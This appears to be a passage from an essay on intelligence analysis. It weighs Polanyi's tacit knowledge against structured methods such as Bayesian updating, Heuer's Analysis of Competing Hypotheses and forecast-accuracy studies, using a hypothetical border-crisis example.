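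This seems right as a description of what the minister receives. He wants to know what the driver's report means alongside the photographs, not to have it broken into smaller claims. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, similarly describes "sensemaking" as central to analysts' work. She says it includes detecting patterns and forming hypotheses, but also assessing confidence and bringing out dissent, which require people to take a synthesis apart again.

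Pili's point about context is more useful to the Polanyians. In Robinson's summary, an analyst can interpret information only within a context, and this context is not readily available before the analysis starts, so someone has to create it. For example, "the 20th" in the intercepted radio message could refer to a delivery of boots, the end of the exercise or the hour of attack. Nothing in the message settles which, so the analyst has to supply a context in which the phrase would make sense.

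This is puzzling because the analyst presumably got her idea of the setting from earlier reports, which she also had to interpret. In practice she starts with a rough context and revises it. On Monday she reads the message as routine because she assumes an exercise is under way. On Wednesday the driver's report makes her less sure of that, so she goes back to the message. This is fine as long as she does go back; otherwise Monday's assumption stays in the assessment as though it were a finding.

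Robinson then says that creating context is "an inherently tacit process", because it takes an understanding that goes beyond explicit information. The argument about context doesn't support so strong a claim, because context can be missing from the reports without being tacit. Much of it could be recorded elsewhere, such as the dates of the last ten exercises, the units that took part and the equipment they brought. The analyst would still have to judge for herself whether those ten exercises are the right comparison for this one. She could write down her reasons for that too, though, as Polanyi argued, she would be relying on some further understanding as she wrote. A more careful claim would be that creating context always has a tacit part, and that nobody knows in advance how large it is.

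Analysts can also make synthesis explicit. Sfetcu describes a scheme by Edward Waltz, a writer on intelligence methods, in which analysts index and sort the data, compare the items and group them under hypotheses, and then build models that would explain the data. They still have to use judgement at each stage, but they leave a record, so a colleague can see which items they put under which hypothesis.

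Niemoczynski offers a rival account of the same step from fragments to a whole. He draws on Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who named abduction, which is reasoning from evidence to the hypothesis that would best explain it. For example, someone who sees white beans on a table near a bag of white beans infers that the loose beans came from the bag. This inference could be wrong, so Peirce thought people should adopt such hypotheses only "on probation". Niemoczynski argues that the logical form of this reasoning does not depend on the human brain. Analysts can judge an explanation by its simplicity, generality and coherence with well-established theories, and he thinks they would do better to learn this logic than to study their own minds.

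A follower of Polanyi would ask who decides that one explanation is simpler than another. "It is an exercise" needs one assumption about Norland's motives, but it leaves the early start, the hospital and the cancelled leave to be explained separately. "It is an attack" explains all three but assumes that a president would risk a war. There is no formula for weighing these against each other, so the analyst has to use her judgement. Niemoczynski's criteria still help, because they give her colleagues something definite to dispute, and they would have much less to go on if she said only that the pieces came together.

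### How much are analysts like scientists?

The rest of Ormerod's argument depends on the third step, that analysts solve problems as scientists do. This is plausible for the early part of an inquiry, when both have to notice something odd and pursue it without knowing where it will lead. Their work differs more after that.

It can be harder for an intelligence analyst than for a chemist to learn which hunches to trust. A chemist who trusts a bad hunch usually finds out, because the reaction fails or another laboratory cannot repeat it, and over the years she learns which of her hunches to follow. But if the Estmark analyst warns of an attack, the minister calls up the reserves, and the 20th passes quietly, the analyst may never learn whether Norland didn't mean to attack or its president changed her mind when she saw the reserves. Even if the analyst did find out, she could learn little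 from one case about how good her judgement is.

The trouble is that a plan a president considered for a week and dropped may leave no trace at all, not that the decision happens only once. Scientists study single events too. The asteroid impact that wiped out most of the dinosaurs left a layer of clay rich in the metal iridium, which led researchers to propose the impact, and a crater in Mexico that others later identified. This fits Polanyi's idea that something real will go on showing itself in unexpected ways.

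Some parts of an analyst's job also provide more feedback than others. A photo interpreter who identifies a tent as a hospital may see ambulances beside it on the next satellite pass, and an analyst who counts brigades can check the count when the brigades drive home. The comparison with science is therefore fairly good for much of an analyst's daily work, but weakest for the question the minister most wants answered.

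Polanyi remarked in 1962 that a man may have "an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea" of how he keeps his balance on a bicycle and still ride it. The same could be true of analysts, which would complicate the advice of Heuer, the CIA veteran behind many structured techniques, that they be self-conscious about how they reach their conclusions. An analyst who follows this advice could sincerely explain her reasoning yet leave out what convinced her and credit the wrong piece of evidence. Onlookers know that a cyclist can ride, however badly he explains it, because he does not fall off. Anyone who claims that an analyst has good judgment she cannot explain needs comparable evidence.

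Analysts, unlike chemists, also face opponents who try to deceive them. If Norland's staff have noticed that Estmark takes field hospitals seriously, they can put up an empty one. Experience may have taught the analyst, correctly, that hospitals go with real operations, but the more she relies on that clue without thinking about it, the more useful it is to a deceiver. Polanyi's scientists also faced false patterns, but most arose by accident or from the scientists' own hopes.

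### From "unavoidable" to "valuable"

Following Ormerod, Robinson argues that because all knowledge has a personal coefficient, trying to eradicate bias completely and take the "personal" out of analysis looks like an "epistemological misstep". He adds that analysts' individual insights may contribute something valuable that nobody anticipated.

If all knowledge has a personal coefficient, nobody can remove the knower's contribution entirely, but it may still be reasonable to reduce it. An intelligence service could accept everything Polanyi says about the knower and still try to make its assessments depend less on which analyst makes them. Tucker takes a position of this sort about informants in a 2024 article that Robinson discusses. He accepts that analysts may use tacit knowledge to judge how reliable a source is, but he considers it inferior to more formal reasoning about probabilities.

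Even if an analyst's personal contribution is unavoidable, it may not be valuable. Imagine that Estmark's service has two experienced analysts on Norland. One looks at the reports and sees an army about to attack, and the other sees an exercise with a new medical unit. Both have drawn on years of tacit knowledge and are committed to their conclusions, but at least one of them is wrong. The personal coefficient cannot make a judgement good, since the mistaken analyst has one too. To show that the contribution is valuable, Ormerod and Robinson need a further premise, that a particular analyst's contribution on a particular kind of question tends to be right more often than whatever would replace it. Polanyi's theory of knowledge does not supply that premise, which is a factual claim about particular people and tasks.

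In the passage that Sfetcu quotes, Ormerod says that the personal coefficient of an analyst's knowledge "affirms" her claims. An analyst affirms a claim when she asserts it and stands behind it, which Polanyi thought someone must do for every claim. But people also say that a second photograph affirms the first, meaning that it gives them more reason to believe it. The analyst's commitment affirms her claim only in the first sense, and Ormerod's wording makes this easy to miss.

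The word "personal" is just as ambiguous. It can refer to an analyst's ten years of watching exercises, dislike of Norland's president, or embarrassment at having missed the last crisis. Polanyi would count the first as personal knowledge and dismiss much of the rest as merely subjective. People who want to remove the personal from analysis usually mean the dislike and the embarrassment, so defending the value of experience does not address their objection.

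Robinson also argues that structured analytic techniques have often disappointed their supporters because they separate intuition from analysis and so prevent analysts from seeing the whole. Yet he says that analysts seldom use these techniques, and he reports Marrin's observation that they may ignore them when short of time or apply them in an unstructured way. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a technique cannot spoil the intuition of analysts who skip it. The techniques may do harm when analysts follow them faithfully, but showing this would require comparing those cases with cases where they do not.

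Robinson is more persuasive when he borrows a comparison from the social theorist Stephen Turner. A driving instructor's rules give a beginner a "functional substitute" for what an experienced driver does without thinking, and Robinson suggests that structured techniques do the same for new analysts. This would explain why experienced analysts find them tedious. But the comparison holds only if the techniques imitate what good analysts already do, and their designers often meant them to counteract what experienced analysts do. Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses tells analysts to look for evidence against each explanation because he thought that experienced people otherwise look for evidence for the one they prefer.

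The best reply on Polanyi's behalf is that structured methods also depend on personal judgement. If the service makes its analysts fill in a table of evidence and hypotheses, somebody still chooses the hypotheses, decides that the hospital counts as one item and the cancelled leave as another, and judges whether each is consistent with an exercise. The minister may not think to look for these judgements in the table. On this view, believing that the personal element has been removed is worse than knowing it is there, because nobody takes responsibility for it. Hunt Lab's *Expert Panel Synthesis (WIP)*, which collects experts' views on rigour in intelligence, includes the related warning that an analysis can count as rigorous and still result in a poor product.

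A defender of Polanyi can also reply that critics have misunderstood personal knowledge. For Polanyi, a knower is bound by standards she did not choose, so an analyst who lets her dislike of the president sway her judgement is failing to exercise personal knowledge. And if nobody had noticed the early date, there would have been no hypothesis to put in the table. Robinson himself wants analysts eventually to submit their work to the most rigorous evaluation possible, through structured techniques or review by colleagues. Analysts would then use personal judgement mainly to find a possible answer, and others would help to test it.

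This position is sensible, and Niemoczynski could accept most of it, since his abductive hypotheses are also guesses awaiting a test. But by accepting it, the Polanyians would lose some of what made their own position distinctive. They would also have to give up the general claim that reducing the personal element is a mistake, and argue about particular measures instead. Replacing the analyst with a newcomer and a checklist would throw away her knowledge of ten autumns. Asking the second analyst to write his own assessment before he reads hers would preserve that knowledge and make the service less dependent on whatever precedent came to her mind first. Polanyi's ideas help to explain what the newcomer would lack, but the minister cannot use them to decide how much to rely on the analyst he has. That depends on how often judgements like hers turn out to be right.

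## How do analysts weigh ambiguous evidence, and where does tacit judgement enter?

Instead of relying on her sense of the whole, the Estmark analyst could try to calculate the chance of an attack using an exact rule from probability theory. The figures below are only an illustration, but they show which parts of her job she can do with the rule and which she must still do without it.

### The border case in numbers

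Before any informant reports, the analyst puts the probability of an attack at 20 per cent. Then three informants (the driver, a railway clerk and a hotel-keeper in the garrison town) each report that the army has cancelled officers' leave. She thinks an informant has a 60 per cent chance of reporting this if Norland is preparing to attack, and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. Each report is therefore three times as probable if Norland is preparing to attack as if it is not, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 3.

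Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. If the three informants reached their conclusions independently, the analyst multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn:

0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75

Odds of 6.75 correspond to a probability of 6.75 ÷ 7.75, or about 87 per cent. But if all three informants heard the story from the same barracks clerk, she effectively has one report and should multiply by 3 only once. The odds are then 0.75, and the probability is about 43 per cent.

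Suppose the analyst thinks it equally likely that the informants share a source and that they don't. The answer is then about 50 per cent, well below the midpoint between 43 and 87. Informants who share a source agree much more often than those who don't, so their agreement is itself evidence that they share one.

So far she has treated every alternative to an attack as an exercise. Then she remembers Norland's bluff three years ago and divides the remaining 80 per cent into 20 for a bluff and 60 for an exercise. An army that is bluffing wants to look as if it is about to attack, so she expects these reports just as much from a bluff. With independent reports, she multiplies the starting figures for attack and bluff by 27 and leaves the figure for exercise alone:

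attack: 0.2 × 27 = 5.4  
bluff: 0.2 × 27 = 5.4  
exercise: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

The probability of an attack is now 5.4 ÷ 11.4, or about 47 per cent.

| Hypotheses considered | Attack, if the reports are independent | Attack, if they repeat one source |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or exercise | 87% | 43% |
| Attack, bluff or exercise | 47% | 33% |

More reports of this kind would not help her much. They could rule out an exercise, but attack and bluff would remain equally likely, so the probability of an attack could never rise above 50 per cent. She needs evidence that a bluffer would be less likely than an attacker to produce, such as deliveries of fresh blood to the field hospital.

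### What she decides before she calculates

Before she multiplied anything, the analyst had to choose the hypotheses, the starting probabilities and the ratios, and decide whether the reports were independent. If she had never thought of a bluff, she would have told the minister 87 per cent, and she could not have found the omission by checking the arithmetic.

Some of these choices can rest on records. If the service's files show that Norland cancelled leave before two of the last ten exercises, 20 per cent is a reasonable guess for how often the report would turn up in peacetime. The files contain no attacks by Norland, so the figure of 60 per cent comes from what she has read about other armies and her feeling for this one. She may be unable to say why she chose 60 rather than 40, yet choosing 40 would lower the ratio to 2 and the first answer from 87 per cent to 67.

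In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi pointed out that no single event can strictly contradict a statement of probability. If the analyst says 47 per cent, she is not wrong whether the 20th passes quietly or Norland attacks. Statisticians deal with this by rejecting an explanation when it would make the observed result too improbable, but Polanyi replied that somebody still has to choose the threshold. He also thought that when someone calls a particular claim probable, she is expressing how confidently she asserts it. On this view, putting a number on the judgement tells the minister how confident the analyst is, but doesn't remove her personal coefficient.

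Polanyi went further with an example from a railway station in Wales, where white pebbles on a lawn spelled out a greeting to passengers. Nobody supposes that the pebbles rolled into place by accident, although any other exact arrangement of them would be just as improbable. People ask whether this arrangement arose by chance because they have recognised a sentence, and they must recognise it before they can calculate any probability.

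The analyst similarly has to see the early start, the hospital and the cancelled leave as a possible pattern before she can ask how probable it is. But this exposes her to an error that passengers reading a greeting hardly risk. She has several hundred photographed objects and dozens of reports to choose from, and in any autumn some set of three would probably look sinister together. If she picks out three afterwards and calculates as though she had been watching for them all along, she will give them too much weight.

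As Polanyi pointed out, a single event cannot contradict a probability estimate, but a long record can show whether an analyst's estimates are reliable. If she repeatedly puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent and attacks follow half the time, her estimates are too low, even though no single case proves it.

### Heuer's matrix

Many analysts would hesitate to invent numbers like these. Heuer's chapter "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) offers them a procedure of the same name (ACH) that doesn't require any.

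He thought that most analysts choose the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence fits, and stop if it does. Psychologists call this satisficing, or settling for the first solution that seems good enough. The trouble is that most of the evidence for a favourite hypothesis usually fits its rivals too. Few people can keep even three hypotheses in mind and remember how each report bears on each of them, so Heuer had analysts write them down. The procedure has eight steps, which the Estmark analyst might follow like this:

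1. She and colleagues with different backgrounds list the possible hypotheses: attack, bluff and exercise. They keep any hypothesis that merely lacks evidence, and drop only those that the evidence counts against.
2. She lists the evidence and arguments, including her own assumptions and anything she would expect to see but hasn't, such as ammunition trucks.
3. She draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. She works along each row, asking whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis. She is looking for diagnostic evidence, which helps to tell the hypotheses apart. A fever, for example, shows that a patient is ill but not which illness she has.
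4. She rewords or adds hypotheses where necessary and removes evidence that fits them all equally well.
5. She works down each column and tries to reject the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it comes first in a rough ranking.
6. She asks how her conclusion would change if the few most important items were wrong or misleading.
7. She reports how likely each hypothesis is compared with the others.
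8. She names future events that would suggest she is mistaken.

Her table might look like this at the third step:

| Evidence | Attack | Bluff | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland announced an exercise | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| It began two weeks early | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The army cancelled leave | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| A field hospital went up | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
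| Nobody has seen ammunition trucks | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |

The analyst removes the announcement because it fits every hypothesis. That leaves one item against an attack, three against an exercise and none against a bluff. Bluff therefore ranks first, but largely because it is so flexible. A bluffer would copy the signs of an attack, and the analyst can explain any missing sign by saying the bluffer did not bother with it. The count also ignores how common bluffs are, unless she adds a row for that.

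Heuer knew that counting inconsistencies was crude, so he let analysts mark strong ones with a double minus, or replace the marks with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Applying Bayes' theorem requires those probabilities and a starting probability for each hypothesis. In *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis*, Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues (2005) worked the same problem with an ACH table and with a Bayesian network, which they treated as a more general form of the table. A Bayesian network is a diagram of probabilities in which an analyst can also record that one item depends on another. She could show, for example, that the hotel-keeper got his story from the clerk, a link that separate rows in a table hide.

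### Unstated judgement in the cells

Heuer did not think his table replaced judgement. He called each mark "a shorthand representation of the complex reasoning" behind it. When the analyst marks the hospital "inconsistent" with an exercise, she relies on ten autumns of seeing what Norland's army brings to exercises. An army surgeon might mark it "consistent" because he knows medical units need practice too.

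Heuer's own example contains an even clearer case. He asks whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993, using evidence he made up to show how the method works. Saddam Hussein's public statement does not help the analyst, because he might say one thing and do another. The strongest item against the hypothesis that Iraq would do nothing, marked with a double minus, is an assumption that Saddam could not accept the loss of face. An analyst who has studied him for years may be right about that, but the double minus doesn't show how she reached that conclusion. In the book's last chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer says that assumptions about another country's interests and habits are especially critical, and asks analysts to test whether different assumptions would change the answer.

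In the book's first chapter, *Thinking About Thinking* (1999), Heuer says that people are not conscious of most of what happens in their minds, a premise Polanyi would have accepted. An analyst can sensibly accept both Polanyi's conclusion that knowledge has to rely on powers we cannot fully inspect and Heuer's conclusion that analysts should put as much of their thinking as they can on paper, where they and others can inspect it.

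Heuer and Polanyi give similar advice about what to do when the parts and the whole disagree. If the table supports one answer and the analyst still believes another, Heuer says she has left out something that influences her and should go back and add it. She might then remember that Norland's president faces an election in spring. This is close to Polanyi's alternation between details and whole, and it can bring an unstated reason into the open. It also allows a stubborn analyst to keep adding rows until the table supports her answer. Her colleagues can see the rows, but they also need to know which ones she added last. Experiments are needed to find out whether all this makes analysts more accurate.

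### Too many explanations

The philosopher Christopher Mole argued in 2012 that competing causal explanations multiply faster than a method like ACH can handle. Two facts, such as the early start and the hospital, have three possible arrangements, since the first may have caused the second, the second may have caused the first, or neither may have caused the other. Three facts have 25, four have 543, and five have 29,281, even if one ignores hidden causes and rules out circular ones. Heuer thought that more than seven hypotheses might be unmanageable and suggested grouping them.

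Most of these arrangements are silly, but some of the odd ones are not. The hospital might have caused the early start, because Norland borrowed it from an ally who wants it back by November. An analyst who had considered only attack, bluff and exercise would probably not have given that explanation a column.

Mole's argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone can list every explanation, but it doesn't show that analysts need to. Causes come before their effects, so if the analyst knows the order in which five events happened, the 29,281 possible causal arrangements fall to 1,024. Many of those differ only in ways that don't matter to the minister, who wants to know about an attack, not about who lent Norland a hospital. The analyst can therefore group hundreds of explanations under "exercise", but she can't write a rule in advance for which differences will matter. People who know the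 subject often dismiss irrelevant explanations without consciously considering them, as Polanyi would expect, but they occasionally dismiss the right one too.

### Looking for the best explanation

Niemoczynski thinks ACH is wrong to judge hypotheses by how little evidence there is against them, since such evidence may exist but not have been found yet. He proposes that analysts instead use abduction to look for the best explanation, with the help of an Abductive Hypothesis Matrix. The analyst rates how well each hypothesis explains each item of evidence, from 1 for a very weak fit to 5 for a very strong one, and chooses the hypothesis with the highest total.

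He tries it on his case of suspected nuclear tests in India. Informants report covert activity, there is building work at test sites, and seismic signals might come from a test. But there are no radioactive traces, the region has a history of earthquakes, and geologists find the signals ambiguous. Concealed testing scores 20, natural seismic activity 15 and no testing 11. Niemoczynski says that ACH would instead favour natural activity, because two items of evidence count against it and three count against each of the others.

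However, the two losing hypotheses overlap. The hypothesis that the tremors were natural is one version of the hypothesis that India was not testing, so the table splits the support for an innocent explanation between two columns. He also says that analysts should read each item in light of the others, so the building work should raise the rating of the seismic signals as evidence of a test. But the building work already has its own row, so an analyst who also uses it to raise the seismic score counts it twice.

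Niemoczynski's complaint that ACH doesn't account for concealment applies more to some later, cruder versions than to the original. Heuer told analysts to ask whether evidence was missing because an enemy was hiding it, and he allowed finer marks than "for" and "against". The ratings from 1 to 5 are a reasonable improvement on a simple tick, but they involve at least as much unstated judgement.

Niemoczynski also accuses Heuer of "psychologism", or reducing analysis to the study of mental processes. He argues that an analyst can know she is prone to bias without knowing whether the evidence supports her conclusion, and that being calm doesn't make her inference sounder. He is right. Anyone who starts from the figures in the border case should get 47 per cent, whatever their mood. But Heuer was trying to explain why people fail to make sound inferences, which is a question about psychology,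 and Polanyi was asking how someone comes to see what the inputs are. Both questions are separate from whether an inference is valid, and logic can't answer them.

### Tracing reports to their origin

Tucker's *From Unreliable Sources* (2024) defends a much more formal approach, at least for assessing what people tell intelligence services. He argues that analysts who weigh hypotheses by tacit knowledge are still following Bayes' theorem, but informally and less rigorously. He also says that when two experienced analysts disagree about an informant, calling their judgements tacit knowledge neither explains nor resolves the disagreement.

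Many services grade informants' reports using the Admiralty Code, in which a letter from A to F stands for the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 for the information's credibility. Most sources reportedly end up as B2, a favourable grade that doesn't make the grader seem gullible. Tucker interprets credibility as the prior probability that the source's claim is true, and reliability as the likelihood that the source would make the claim if it were true. He objects that the code lists the two without combining them.

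His most striking result concerns sources who are nearly worthless. An analyst asks an informant for a seven-digit code, and the informant, who has forgotten it, blurts out a number. Nobody should believe him, but if a second informant who has had no contact with the first blurts out the same number, the chance of a coincidence is one in ten million. The analyst can now be fairly sure that the two answers have a common origin, even though she trusts neither informant.

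Tucker proposes that analysts work in three stages. They first ask whether the agreement between reports is too unlikely to be a coincidence, then trace how the information travelled, and only then ask what the common origin was. The middle stage matters because the origin may be a rumour or a plot. He thinks that if agencies had traced what informants were saying about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war, they would probably have found that the stories shared an origin in political organisations in the West rather than in events in Iraq.

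The border calculation depended on this question. Leave is either cancelled or not, so several gossips could easily agree by chance that it was. But if the driver and the hotel-keeper both said that the Fourth Brigade's officers had to be back by six on the evening of the 17th, coincidence would be a poor explanation. The analyst would then need to find out whether the two men had talked to each other. Tucker says the analyst can do without precise numbers in cases like this because the gap between the hypotheses is so wide.

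His own definitions do not support his claim that a single source can never make a statement more probable than the source is reliable. Suppose the analyst already thought an attack 60 per cent likely when the driver's report arrived. With the likelihoods used above, 60 per cent and 20 per cent, the probability would rise to about 82 per cent, well above the report's likelihood of 60 per cent. It's still wise to look for a second source, but for other reasons.

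Tucker accepts that analysts never have a complete list of what affects an informant's reliability, and usually lack one of a story's possible origins, so they have to rely on background knowledge. He insists that these judgements are not tacit, since they have reasons and rest on facts and theories. Polanyi would answer that a person can have reasons without being able to state them all. But Tucker is right to prefer explicit modelling wherever the analyst can do it. If she draws a diagram of who told whom, a colleague who knows that the hotel-keeper is the clerk's cousin can correct it.

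### Without probabilities

Yakov Ben-Haim, an Israeli engineer who has written about strategic intelligence, doubts that analysts always have probabilities to work with. People act on what they know, and nobody can know today what Norland's president will learn next week, so there may be no sound basis for assigning a probability to her choice. He proposes info-gap theory instead, in which analysts start from the best available estimate and work out how wrong it could be before a decision based on it would fail. He calls this margin the decision's robustness.

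The border figures illustrate the question, though Ben-Haim might not accept the probabilities they use. Suppose the minister will call up the reserves if the chance of an attack is at least 25 per cent. With three hypotheses and independent reports, each likelihood ratio could fall from 3 to about 1.15 before he should decide against the call-up. If the reports repeat one source, the ratio could fall only to 1.5. In either case he can call up the reserves without knowing whether the true ratio is 2, 3 or 4, so the analyst need not estimate it more precisely.

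This is useful when people are arguing over a figure that makes no difference to the decision. But the margin does not measure how likely the error is to stay inside it, and if the best estimate is wildly wrong, knowing what happens near it helps little. Someone also has to choose what to vary. The calculation varied only the ratio, not the list of hypotheses, although adding the bluff to that list had cut the estimated chance of an attack by 40 percentage points.

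### Which problems come apart?

Bayesian calculation and ACH both require the analyst to divide a problem into pieces and judge them one at a time. In *Understanding the complexity of intelligence problems*, Menkveld (2021) tries to identify when this will work. He measures complexity roughly by the number of relevant people or things and the number of interactions between them. (Herbert's epistemic complexity concerns who knows what and on what grounds.) Five people or things have 10 possible pairings, while a hundred have 4,950. Menkveld calls this growth exponential. It is slower than that, but still much too fast for intelligence collectors to keep up with.

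An analyst can simplify by treating groups as single units if she can study what happens inside each group without considering the others, and study how the groups affect one another without looking inside them. This works for a brigade that follows orders, but probably not for one whose commander is plotting against the president.

Menkveld distinguishes complexity from difficulty, so concealment and deception make a problem harder to investigate but not more complex. To test his view that complexity reduces certainty, he examined 217 assessments that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD produced in one month. The more people or things an assessment involved, the less often its writers gave it their highest level of likelihood, and they never gave that level to an assessment of future effects. The study measured the analysts' certainty, not their accuracy. He recommends ACH for fairly simple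 problems, such as whether a regime used chemical weapons in a particular attack, and a more interpretive approach for complex ones.

Spoor (2025), in *Intelligence for a complex environment*, instead distinguishes complicated problems from complex ones. Landing a robot on Mars is complicated, but Mars doesn't change in response, and engineers can solve the problem part by part. In a complex system, the parts adapt to one another, and their interactions drive what the whole does. An analyst who studies the parts separately will miss those interactions.

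The border crisis is partly like this. The analyst cannot work out the probability of an attack and then give it to the minister to act on, because calling up the reserves may change that probability. Norland might cancel more leave in reply, and a report of cancelled leave would no longer mean what it did before. She can still give one estimate for if he calls up the reserves and another for if he doesn't. This works for a move or two, but after several rounds of response there are too many branches and she has no basis for the figures.

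In his foreword to Moore's *Sensemaking* (2011), the intelligence writer Gregory Treverton recommends "sensemaking" for the least predictable problems, which he calls "complexities". Analysts and policymakers would work together, sometimes breaking events down and sometimes combining several perspectives, and would keep considering new hypotheses. This sounds much like Polanyi's alternation, but Treverton admits that most of the method has yet to be worked out.

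Where decomposition fails, an experienced person's grasp of the whole may fail too. Spoor says that exact prediction is often impossible in complex systems because small causes can have large effects. This limits intuition as much as it limits a table. An analyst with a good feel for Norland may notice sooner that the situation has changed, which is valuable, but she still can't foresee what a nervous sentry will do.

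### Good integrations and compelling errors

Tacit integration explains how the analyst can notice that a date, a hospital and a rumour might belong together before she can say why. It also explains how she can fill in a cell in seconds, though writing out her reasons would take an afternoon.

Polanyi's account does not explain how to tell a good integration from a compelling error. CIA's *Thinking and Writing* repeats a story from Malcolm Gladwell's *Blink* about experts who agreed that a supposedly ancient sculpture was a fake but could not say how they knew. The Getty Museum, which had bought the statue, for years labelled it as either Greek, from about 530 BC, or a modern forgery, although people often tell the story as a triumph of intuition. The experts may well have been right, but their certainty and agreement could not establish that, especially since people with similar training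 can share a mistake.

Polanyi's idea that something real will keep showing itself suggests a better test. If the analyst thinks she sees an attack coming, she can write down what she would expect to happen by the 17th that would be unlikely in a bluff or an exercise. Suppose she names deliveries of fresh blood, which she judges five times as likely before an attack as in either other case. If the blood arrives, the probability of an attack rises from 47 per cent to about 82 per cent. Because she named the sign beforehand, nobody can accuse her of choosing it afterwards to fit her view. But the figure of five is still her own judgement, and the minister would want to know how good her judgements of that kind have been.

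## How accurate is experienced judgement, and do structured techniques improve it?

Estmark's minister cannot tell how good his analyst's judgement is from how sure she sounds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned this as a young man in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt he knew each candidate well enough to predict their performance. The training school's results showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as confident the next time.

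In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when people should trust a professional's intuition. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuition usually works.

### When does intuition earn trust?

They agreed that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions. There must be cues that reliably predict what happens next, and people must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

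Nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. This knowledge was tacit until researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The nurses' knowledge was trustworthy because the babies they worried about did turn out to be ill.

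Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease he had predicted. A warning that makes an enemy back down misleads in the opposite way, because it looks like a false alarm.

In a 1992 review of research on many professions, James Shanteau listed photo interpreters among the experts who perform well and intelligence analysts among those who perform poorly. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An analyst may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, but feedback on her long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The Estmark analyst may feel as sure of what Norland's president will do when cornered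 as of what a normal convoy looks like.

Even people who have learned real cues use them inconsistently. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. He then worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each part of the test, and used those weights as a formula to judge new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, probably because they gave the same answer to the same test every time, which people don't do. So some of what is personal in a judgement is just inconsistency. Such a formula needs many similar cases with known outcomes, so Estmark could not build one for wars with Norland, but it might build one for convoys.

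### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

In the best-known test of political judgement, published in 2005, Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events. Kahneman and Klein say these experts were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, add that the experts beat undergraduates but did much worse than the better statistical models. The experts were also overconfident, and experience did not help.

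Mandel and Barnes got a very different result when they studied working analysts. They examined 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011 by 15 analysts in the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. Internal versions of the unit's reports gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely". Two outside experts later established what had happened.

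The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 90 per cent therefore costs (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if the event happens, and 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes broke down like this:

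0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events in the set that happened, would have scored 0.240. The analysts improved on this by 0.182 because they gave higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that did not. They lost 0.016 through imperfect calibration, because their stated probabilities did not exactly match how often the events happened. By this measure their forecasts accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes (0.182 ÷ 0.240), compared with about 20 per cent for the best of Tetlock's experts.

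The analysts' calibration suffered mainly because they were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes reduced the average calibration error from about 13 percentage points to 5 by replacing forecast probabilities of 75 per cent with 90, 90 with 100, and so on. They worked out these replacements from the same forecasts they tested them on, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

Experience did seem to help in Canada. When one event happened and another did not, senior analysts had given the first a higher probability about 95 per cent of the time, and junior analysts about 91 per cent. This is the best evidence in favour of the experienced analyst, but nobody assigned the questions at random, so the senior analysts may have written about more predictable subjects. They also probably knew more facts and more people to ask, advantages unrelated to tacit knowledge.

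A manager reviewed each of these forecasts, and the analysts usually consulted other experts and officials while drafting. Mandel and Barnes call the forecasts an organisational product. The study therefore shows what a well-run unit can do, but not how much any one analyst's intuition contributed.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, objected that the Canadians had easier questions. Tetlock's experts often forecast five or more years ahead, while 96 per cent of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year. More than half of those forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which is nearly perfect. The raters who sorted the forecasts by difficulty already knew the outcomes.

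One of the forecasts was that two unnamed countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. Suppose an analyst gives each of a hundred possible wars a 10 per cent chance, and one breaks out. Her Brier score is 0.018, far better than the Canadian average, although she gave no useful warning of the war. Estmark's minister would care much more about that war than about the ninety-nine that did not happen.

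Mandel and Barnes later tested whether easy topics explained the good results. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, they examined a larger set of 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. The forecasts used words such as "likely", which the researchers converted into numbers. The analysts were again well calibrated and too cautious, and they did as well on the key judgements of their reports as on the rest. This makes easy topics a less likely explanation but does not rule them out, because an important question can still be easy, and the earlier study found only a weak relationship between importance and difficulty.

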